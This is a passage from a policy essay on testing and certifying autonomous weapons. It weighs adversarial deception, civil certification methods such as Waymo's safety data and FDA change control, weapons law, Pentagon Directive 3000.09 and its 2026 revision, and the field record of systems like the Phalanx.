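Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that deception worked on people long before such software existed, and Kosovo and the wooden launchers support them. One of Haun's strikes shows that a skilled person can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive him. In May 1999 he bombed a barn near the village of Viti. Intelligence had placed tanks in the area, there were earth banks like those used to shelter tanks, and heavy tracks led to the door. The tanks had left the day before, and a farming family had moved its sheep, tractor and car inside. Haun believed for more than ten years that he had hit armour. He had relied on things that usually accompany a tank, as did the network that learned to recognise grass.

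Software may also detect some deceptions that fool people. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI-powered recognition counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but adds that the models need continuous updates to stay accurate as the enemy adapts. Testers therefore have to try the same deceptions on both soldiers and the machine.

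Autonomous weapons and soldiers differ most in how a failure spreads and how it ends. If 200 weapons with the same software each meet a vehicle whose disguise always defeats that software, all 200 fail. If the disguise fooled each soldier independently half the time, 200 soldiers would make about 100 errors, and the first few to see through it could warn the rest.

The army can then retrain the model, possibly within days if it has the images, and send the new version to every weapon. No army can retrain all its soldiers that fast, but soldiers often don't need retraining, because an officer can radio them to look out for trucks with stripes. According to Humphreys, a classifier would need thousands of images of striped vehicles, and somebody has to collect and label them first. Testers then have to check the new version.

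### How long a test result lasts

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because the Russians can change the paint once the classifier has learned it. Haun found that the same tactics rarely worked in Kosovo for more than a few days. Test results become outdated as deceptions change, because each test measures the weapon's performance only against the deceptions in use at the time.

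Suppose the enemy finds an effective new deception once every 30 days on average, at random times. At the earlier pace of 50 trials a day, proving an error rate below 1% takes six days, and there is an 18% chance that a new deception will appear in that time. After the test, the result has an even chance of being out of date within three weeks. Proving a rate below 0.1% takes two months, and there is an 86% chance that a new deception will make the result out of date before the test ends.

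Retesting after each update adds to the work. If the army has a file of ten known deceptions and wants to show an error rate below 1% against each, it needs 2,990 trials without an error, which take two months on the range, while the enemy produces a new deception every month. With recordings, the tester can replay the nine older deceptions overnight and spend six days filming the new one, which seems manageable for one weapon in one setting. Filming the new deception in each of the earlier 120 combinations of target, terrain, weather and crew would take almost two years.

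The army also has to notice when a test result no longer holds. This is difficult because a missed target leaves little evidence, and a decoy that burns convincingly looks like a successful strike. An enemy that recovers an unexploded weapon may be able to study its software for months and save the most effective deception until it matters most.

A red team could provide a different kind of evidence, for example that six engineers with a copy of the software and a month found two deceptions, and that the weapon erred in 30% of trials against one and 12% against the other. For comparison, a red team with the same budget could try to deceive soldiers doing the same task. An outsider could check the comparison if it included a date and a description of what the attackers knew. It would still measure the weapon's performance only against those six engineers, and an enemy state can hire more.

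## Certification methods from aircraft, cars and medical devices

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices also have to approve systems that nobody can test in every condition. Besides test results, they consider how engineers built the system, where its owner may use it, how its maker checks updates, and who must report accidents. All three fields are adapting these methods to machine learning.

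### Aircraft

DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators both accept for aircraft software, relies on traceability. Engineers write down what the software must do, divide that into smaller requirements, and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. An inspector can then pick any line of the program and find out why it is there.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why traceability fails for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from many numbers that a training program has adjusted, and nobody can link any one of them to a requirement such as "detect the runway".

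The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has developed an alternative called learning assurance, which traces a model back to its data. The developer states the conditions of use, shows that the data represent those conditions and are correctly labeled, and keeps records that let an auditor reconstruct the training. The developer then tests the model on independent data, calculates a bound on how much its performance may drop on new inputs, and shows that the copy installed in the aircraft behaves like the original. Such bounds usually assume that the new inputs come from the same conditions as the old, so they would not hold if tractors became 50 times more common in the planting season.

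Much of this is still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Earlier issues covered systems that assist people or work alongside them. The proposed issue adds advanced automation, where EASA says the human user may be remote or absent. SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and set a publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

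The first version of the joint standard will leave out the most dangerous functions. Aviation engineers grade each function by the harm its failure could do, from level A, where it could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The standard excludes levels A and B, and EASA will not at first accept machine learning at those levels either. A function whose failure would probably kill even a few people is normally graded A or B, so a network that chose targets would be out of scope, and an army would have no finished aviation standard to apply to it. This doesn't mean such a network would be worse than a soldier, since aircraft functions at those levels must fail far less often than soldiers are likely to err.

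The American regulator, the FAA, works case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, on the evidence needed for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on how developers build a model, and wants more evidence about the finished model, including its expected error and how reliable that estimate is. Evidence about the finished model is more useful for a parity claim, because even complete records of training don't show how often a network mistakes a truck for a gun.

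### Cars and the assurance case

A self-driving car can crash even though every part of it works. For example, its software may mistake a white lorry for sky even when the camera image is sharp. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. Developers who follow it list the conditions that could trigger these errors, reduce the known dangers, and look for evidence that few unknown ones remain.

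UL 4600, first issued in 2020, sets out what belongs in an assurance case, which carmakers usually call a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a taxi can safely carry passengers around Phoenix without a driver. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the taxi detects pedestrians at night and stops safely if a sensor fails. UL 4600 lists the subjects that the argument must address but sets no pass mark, so the developer must propose and defend one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes a safety case before it releases a new configuration of its system.

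An outsider can read an assurance case and challenge its weakest step, which is hard to do with a single test score. But a bad assurance case can give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway.

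### Waymo's crash record

The best example of a machine matching people at a dangerous task comes from Waymo's record after release. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The approximate totals are:

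| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. If the human figures are right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes, based on three such crashes, is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the interval is about 79% to 85%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. It has driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies.

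The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes because it assumes that 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the human total would be about 700 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

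*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, supports this. The researchers classified crash descriptions by hand and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by their employer, the American road-safety institute IIHS, the result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little mileage data.

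The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. The cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as crashes with injuries. That seems a good answer to the point about empty cars, but it doesn't address the one about freeways.

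Phil Koopman, a safety engineer, raised broader objections in a December 2025 post to a mailing list about system safety. He argued that each software update may make earlier miles a poorer guide to a car's current safety, that companies have a motive to choose a flattering human baseline, and that a good average can hide particular kinds of dangerous driving. Waymo combines miles from many software versions because separating them would leave too few miles per version for firm conclusions. Its record therefore shows that its cars have been safer than human drivers on average, but doesn't establish that the current version is safer.

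Waymo's baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers. This is reasonable for judging whether the taxis make the roads safer, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Anyone testing an autonomous weapon must similarly choose whether to compare it with soldiers as they perform in war or with well-rested soldiers.

The comparison was possible because there were records of miles driven as well as crashes. American rules require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not how far the cars have driven. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Police forces had also been recording human crashes for decades, and Waymo publishes its data files so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. Roads and traffic also change slowly, so last year's driving is a fair guide to this year's.

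Most of this evidence arrived after Waymo had put its cars on public roads, but simulations can provide some evidence before release. Waymo simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An army could replay its known mistaken attacks in the same way, but it would have to replay correct decisions too. Otherwise it would be testing the machine only on cases where people had failed.

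### Medical devices

Clinical evaluation of medical software checks whether the output is medically meaningful, whether the software calculates it correctly, and whether it is accurate enough for the patients who will depend on it. A weapon that attacked the tank in the museum yard could pass the equivalent of the second check by correctly identifying a tank, yet fail the first because a tank is not always a valid target.

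Many medical devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Weapons testers shouldn't copy this, because if each weapon is compared only with an earlier one, small declines in performance can add up over generations.

The American regulator, the FDA, has a more promising approach to updates. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, though some other changes still need one (Brown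 and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). For example, a company might get permission to retrain its chest-scan software on images from new scanners, provided that each version reaches a specified accuracy on images set aside for testing.

This method suits weapons that must be retrained as the enemy changes its disguises. An army could get approval in advance to retrain a weapon on pictures of newly disguised military trucks, provided that the new version passed all the old tests and wrongly attacked no more civilian vehicles than the previous version. Adding a new type of target would require a full review. The plan would specify only the kind of change and the test for it, so the army would not need to predict the disguise. But testing would take as long as it does without a plan, so an update could still be out of date before it passed.

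After a medical device goes on sale, American rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. These reports can't supply an error rate, because many mistakes go unnoticed and nobody counts every use. They can still reveal a pattern that leads to a recall.

### An assurance case for a weapon

Consider the earlier claim about a weapon that attacks self-propelled guns, by day, in open farmland with civilian traffic, in the hands of crews with four weeks' training. An assurance case for it might contain six claims:

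| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon can fire only in daylight and inside a set area | Engineering tests of the locks | Little, since ordinary methods are enough |
| It wrongly attacks no more civilian vehicles per thousand in view than crews with guided missiles do | Trials of the weapon and the crews in the same scenes | The crews' error rate in combat |
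| This remains true when the enemy uses decoys and disguises | Red-team trials against the weapon and the crews | An upper limit on errors under unknown deceptions |
| Crews keep to the permitted conditions | Exercises with typical crews | Evidence of what crews do under fire |
| Every update passes its tests before crews receive it | An approved change plan and test recordings that the developers have never seen | Proof that testing can keep up with the enemy |
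| The army will notice mistaken attacks and withdraw the weapon if there are too many | Investigation of a random sample of attacks | Reliable ground truth from the battlefield |

A failure in one row can outweigh good evidence in another. For example, ten thousand faultless trials on a range would not make up for a disguise that made the weapon attack buses. The claim about deception seems the weakest, because more money and trials would improve the evidence for it but never produce the missing limit.

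An army can strengthen the case by making a narrower claim. If it could show that the set area contained no civilian vehicles, the crews' error rate would matter much less. It would then need strong evidence that no civilian vehicles were there and that none would enter. This is often possible at sea but harder on farmland, where farmers drive vehicles.

### Attempts to certify weapons

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed a scheme for certifying weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). Campaigners for a ban want "meaningful human control" of each weapon. Cummings finds the phrase too vague and argues that people under time pressure often control weapons badly. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government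 investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

Cummings would instead rely on two layers of "meaningful human certification". In the first, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. In the second, the manufacturer and the armed forces must prove that the weapon can identify such targets, and respond to unexpected events, significantly better than people could in similar circumstances. She would end the indemnity that protects American arms manufacturers when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passed certification.

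The proposal assigns the burden of proof but doesn't explain how to meet it. Cummings wrote that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors, and she left the certification standards for others to set. Her example of a weapon that already passes is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which is very accurate against fixed, well-mapped targets. People choose those targets in advance, so the Tomahawk's record is evidence that it aims well, not that it can select targets well. Another of her cases, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, shows why this difference matters, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for a guided bomb.

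The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets rules for military AI in general. It is meant partly to assure Parliament and the public that the ministry adopts AI safely and responsibly. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, AI projects must comply with the law and with five principles, including reliability and human responsibility. The directive also gives guidance on safety, security and assurance. *Principles into Practice*, an online guide to military AI ethics, adds that staff involved with AI systems must be suitably qualified.

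A project that met these sensible requirements would probably produce better evidence, but meeting them would not show that a weapon makes no more mistakes than soldiers. The public also had no access to the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page of the same guide.

### What an army can borrow

Stated operating conditions are the easiest method to borrow, because an army can write them down and build some of them into the weapon. Keeping to them is harder, because an army that stops using a weapon in fog may lose a position, whereas a taxi company that stops for snow loses a day's fares. Limits that depend on a commander's restraint are therefore weaker evidence than a lock that the crew can't override. An army can also adopt change control if it accepts that crews will sometimes have to wait for an update.

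Incident reporting would only partly work for autonomous weapons. A government could require its forces to report every suspected mistaken attack, along with the number of attacks and the hours of use, which would avoid the gap in the American rules for cars. But while a road crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and someone who wants compensation, there may be nobody able to report a mistaken attack behind enemy lines to the army responsible, so the reported number would be a minimum.

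Civil standards are less useful for dealing with an enemy. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but leaves deliberate attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard. The first issue of the joint aviation standard also excludes information security, and EUROCAE is preparing another report on that subject. Protection against hacking would be useful to an army, but an enemy can also fool a weapon without hacking it, for example by using a plywood gun as a decoy.

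Independent oversight is also harder to arrange for weapons than for airliners. EASA doesn't build or fly airliners, but Britain's Ministry of Defence, which issued JSP 936, also buys and uses weapons. After the Nimrod review, Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority to separate safety regulation from the people operating the aircraft. A similar body could inspect autonomous weapons, and that would be a real improvement, but it would still belong to the ministry, so people in the country under attack would have little reason to trust it.

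Waymo publishes data on its driverless taxis. Publishing an autonomous weapon's error rates by terrain, weather and type of vehicle would help outsiders check the weapon, but the enemy could use the same data to decide where to hide. An army could instead show the full data to inspectors with security clearance and publish only their conclusion, though everyone else would have to take that conclusion on trust.

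Finally, a patient who accepts the risk of a medical device usually hopes to benefit from it, and people who share the roads with Waymo's taxis benefit if the taxis crash less. A farmer who lives near an enemy gun benefits from an autonomous weapon only if it is safer for him than what the army would otherwise use. Doctors may reasonably accept a treatment that is slightly worse in one respect because the same patient gains in another. But if an army accepts a few extra mistaken attacks by its weapon in return for fewer casualties among its own soldiers, the farmer bears the extra risk for the soldiers' benefit.

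## What law and military policy require before fielding, and what is done

The law of war leaves each state to check its own weapons, and no international body certifies them as EASA certifies airliners. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this check a weapons review.

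More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Outsiders know of at most a few dozen states that review new weapons regularly. Others may do so in secret, since the protocol doesn't require states to publish a review or even disclose that one took place.

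Article 36 contains no error limit and doesn't mention human performance. The reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 3 in every 100 civilian vehicles it encounters, and soldiers wrongly attack 2. The weapon would fail a test that required it to match soldiers, but an army could still direct it at military targets, so it would probably pass the review, perhaps with limits on where the army may use it. Unguided artillery passes for much the same reason. It is lawful against a position in an empty desert and usually unlawful against one in a crowded town, and a single error rate probably couldn't cover both.

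Comparing weapons does become legally relevant later, when someone plans an attack. Article 57 of the same protocol requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to reduce harm to civilians. A commander who could send either an autonomous weapon or a crew with guided missiles would therefore have a legal reason to want to know which makes fewer mistakes. But no article requires anyone to collect that information beforehand.

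### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One repeats the duty to review new weapons and another calls for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment, but neither sets a standard that a weapon must meet.

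The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second ban is closer to a performance standard, but it concerns predictability. A perfectly predictable weapon could still choose targets worse than soldiers do, and no one could test for compliance until "adequately" was defined.

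A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how negotiators weakened the text over the last two days. The treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. Russia then rejected "negotiate", and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also dropped. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be legally binding. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Any one of them can block the result because they decide by consensus.

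Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both governments, as does Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But a better outcome for the majority would not necessarily have helped testers. The drafts Løvold quotes were about codifying existing law, which has no error limit, and adding rules where necessary.

### The American directive

US rules are more specific than the treaties. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new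 data, which would help if an enemy kept changing its disguises.

The directive is also right to count human error, jamming and decoys as causes of failure, because a manufacturer then can't easily excuse a bad result by blaming the crew.

The directive's standard is much vaguer than its list of tests, and it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. "As anticipated" depends on what the army expected, so a weapon expected to make mistakes in 5% of attacks works as anticipated if it makes that many. The directive calls for a low risk of "unintended engagements", but defines this as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without specifying how to balance mistaken attacks against missed targets.

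An unintended engagement also differs slightly from a mistaken attack, because the directive defines unintended engagements mainly by what commanders and operators intended to hit. If faulty intelligence leads a commander to order strikes on every vehicle in a civilian depot, and the weapon hits them, the attacks are mistaken but not obviously unintended. A tester who used the directive's definition would have to count attacks on unlawful targets separately.

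The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive gives no figures for these thresholds and doesn't require a comparison with soldiers. The Pentagon may have set thresholds in other documents, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check whether a weapon meets them.

### Senior review and its exceptions

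Besides testing, many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before approving fielding, they must verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that someone will watch for changes in how and where it is used, and that lawyers have reviewed it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

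Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups that an operator has selected | A loitering munition whose operator picks each target |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles | The Phalanx |
| Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | A gun protecting a robot boat from drones |
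| Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects | An automatic drone jammer |

These exemptions mostly make sense, because mistaking one object for another in a cleared area is less dangerous than misjudging a person. The first is the hardest to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. A weapon classed as semi-autonomous could therefore skip the review and still end up choosing its own targets.

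The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The exemptions and the waiver cover only that review, so the directive's testing rules still apply to all these weapons.

Almost nobody outside the Pentagon can see how it applies its directive on autonomous weapons. In 2023 a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026). The directive,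 however, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and provides for weapons that attack without further intervention by an operator.

Article 36 binds Britain but not the United States. In *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), the Ministry of Defence explains that military lawyers at its doctrine centre carry out the reviews and advise at several stages of a purchase. They ask whether a weapon would cause unnecessary suffering or be indiscriminate, but they don't apply a numerical accuracy standard. JSP 936 adds assurance rules for AI projects. The United States has published more detailed rules on testing autonomous weapons, but neither country publishes the evidence on which it approved a particular weapon.

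### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Searches of news coverage up to early December found no published revision, so it is not known whether the testing rules have changed.

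The memorandum can be used to argue for either more testing or less. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also says that AI must be reliable and robust and requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, to assure this. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. These definitions work well for testers, but "as required" again means that someone else must set the requirements.

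Two other provisions could help more. The memorandum asks for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Standard methods would make it easier to compare different weapons' test results. However, officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate", and any they keep secret can't reassure outsiders.

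In his June letter, Senator Gallego questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse how the changes might affect American troops. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and requested answers by 26 June. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

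Horowitz's confidence seems reasonable for some errors. Commanders quickly hear about a weapon that jams or shoots at their own side, and they have good reason to get rid of it. But they may never hear about one that burns a farmer's truck behind enemy lines. The army's interest in reliability therefore protects less against the errors that the performance objection is mainly about.

### Fewer testers and a faster timetable

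The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests in which typical users operate weapons in realistic conditions. Under the directive, it also judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards for these tests. It doesn't buy weapons, so it has less reason than a programme's managers to want a good result.

In a memo of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to eliminate work that was redundant or that no statute required. He capped its staff, previously about 94 people, at 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive.

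The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some processes were streamlined, but the reorganised office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, nearly four for each of its 46 remaining posts, compared with fewer than two before. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on extra programmes, subjects they lacked the expertise to judge, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract also disrupted staff access to test data for about two months.

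Staff also feared that the armed forces could avoid some operational tests by using a faster buying route called the middle tier of acquisition, which GAO describes as a growing area within the department. The directive's testing rules apply to autonomous weapons whether or not they are on the test office's oversight list. But if a weapon isn't on the list, the service that wants it largely judges the evidence itself.

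Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also shortened the timetable, setting a target of making new commercial models available to the department within 30 days of their public release. It created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including testing rules. The board can't waive the operational testing that federal law requires for major weapons programmes before full production, but the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are easier to set aside because they are only department policy.

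At the earlier pace of 50 trials a day, an army could run 1,500 trials in 30 days. If the weapon made no mistakes, the army could say with 95% confidence that the weapon's error rate was below about 0.2% in the one setting tested. But telling a 4% error rate from the soldiers' 5% takes about 6,700 trials of the weapon and as many of the soldiers. An army that already had enough labelled recordings, and had already tested soldiers on them, could run a new model through them overnight. Without that preparation, a 30-day target leaves too little time to compare the model with soldiers unless the model makes far fewer errors.

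The target covers general-purpose models, most of which will probably never be used in a weapon. A model that drafts supply orders doesn't need 6,700 trials against soldiers. The difficulty arises if the same model, or its successor a few months later, is built into a weapon, because a substantially different algorithm would then need a new senior review and perhaps new trials.

### The cost of waiting

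The Pentagon has a serious argument for speed, because troops have to face drones without a new defence while testers study it. On 5 November 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The January strategy applied similar reasoning to AI in general, treating slowness as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned systems.

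Delay can also harm civilians. If a new weapon would make half as many mistaken attacks as the crews it replaces, each month of testing is another month of mistaken attacks at the crews' higher rate.

This argument is strongest for weapons like the Phalanx, which shoot at incoming objects, because the people they protect can die if they fail to fire. Hegseth's November order concerns equipment of roughly this kind. The argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles among civilian traffic, because nobody yet knows whether fielding it early would save those civilians or kill more of them. Recording the harm caused by each delay is a good idea, but the record will be one-sided unless officials also include mistaken attacks by weapons fielded early.

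### Whether this process could verify parity

Even if every method worked, the present process probably couldn't verify that autonomous weapons choose targets as well as humans do, because it doesn't require anyone to compare the two. Weapons reviewers check whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and American testers check whether it works as anticipated. A weapon could pass both checks without anyone having measured how often soldiers make the same mistakes. The Pentagon may have made such comparisons in secret, but outsiders can't examine them.

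Much of this could change without a treaty or a scientific advance. The under secretary who oversees the reliability thresholds could set one relative to trained crews, for example that a weapon make no more mistaken attacks than they do per thousand civilian vehicles in view. The test office would need enough people to run the crews through the same trials as the weapon. GAO auditors, or congressional staff with security clearances, could then check the results.

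In the summer of 2026 a Senate committee approved new rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reports that the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the waiver board could not waive them. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. As with driverless cars, incident reports alone would not give Congress an error rate.

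## The record of autonomous weapons already in use

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer doubts about testing by arguing that the weapons have been in service for decades, so nobody needs to guess from trials. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that armed forces will use them lawfully, "as many already have for decades". Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, wrote that more than two dozen armed forces had close-in guns with an automatic mode, and that countries had used such weapons for decades without opposition.

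This reply is strong because real service includes conditions a test range lacks, such as exhausted crews and an enemy trying to win. Waymo's best evidence also came from ordinary driving. If autonomous weapons were as bad at choosing targets as some critics predict, forty years of use should have produced more known disasters.

Wood also gives reasons to expect a good record. Most autonomous weapons attack equipment, and a missile flying at a ship can only be hostile. Warships don't look like civilian vessels. Military aircraft fly much faster than airliners and carry IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio device that answers a coded challenge. He concedes that some anti-tank weapons, which recognise vehicles by sound or vibration, might attack a tractor or digger, but leaves it to commanders to keep such weapons away from farms and building sites.

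### What anyone can count

Years in service are a poor measure of how often a weapon has been used to attack. The Phalanx is a last line of defence, so a ship can carry one for decades without firing it at an enemy. Horowitz explains that the operator of a close-in gun normally picks the targets and switches to automatic mode when there are too many to handle, so even a full list of the gun's shots would mix targets chosen by the operator with those chosen by the machine.

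| Weapons | Public figures on use | Some known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in guns, such as the Phalanx | Years in service, but no full count of automatic engagements | Hit an American battleship (1991) and an American aircraft (1996) |
| Longer-range air defences, such as Patriot and Aegis | Partial counts for some campaigns | Shot down friendly aircraft (2003, 2024) |
| Radar-seeking missiles | No full count of what they hit | Hit a house in Bulgaria (1999) and an American Patriot battery (2003) |
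| Loitering munitions | No count that separates automatic attacks from operators' attacks | Disputed reports from Libya (2020) |

In the 1991 case, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to distract an Iraqi missile. The frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at the chaff, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*. Five years later, during an exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing the gun's practice target. Both incidents happened over open water, where such guns should perform best.

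The 2003 missile strike shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a mistake. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, said that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi and "did the right thing". The missile also worked as designed, since it found a radar and hit it, but a tester would still have to record an attack on the wrong target.

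### The *Vincennes*, 1988

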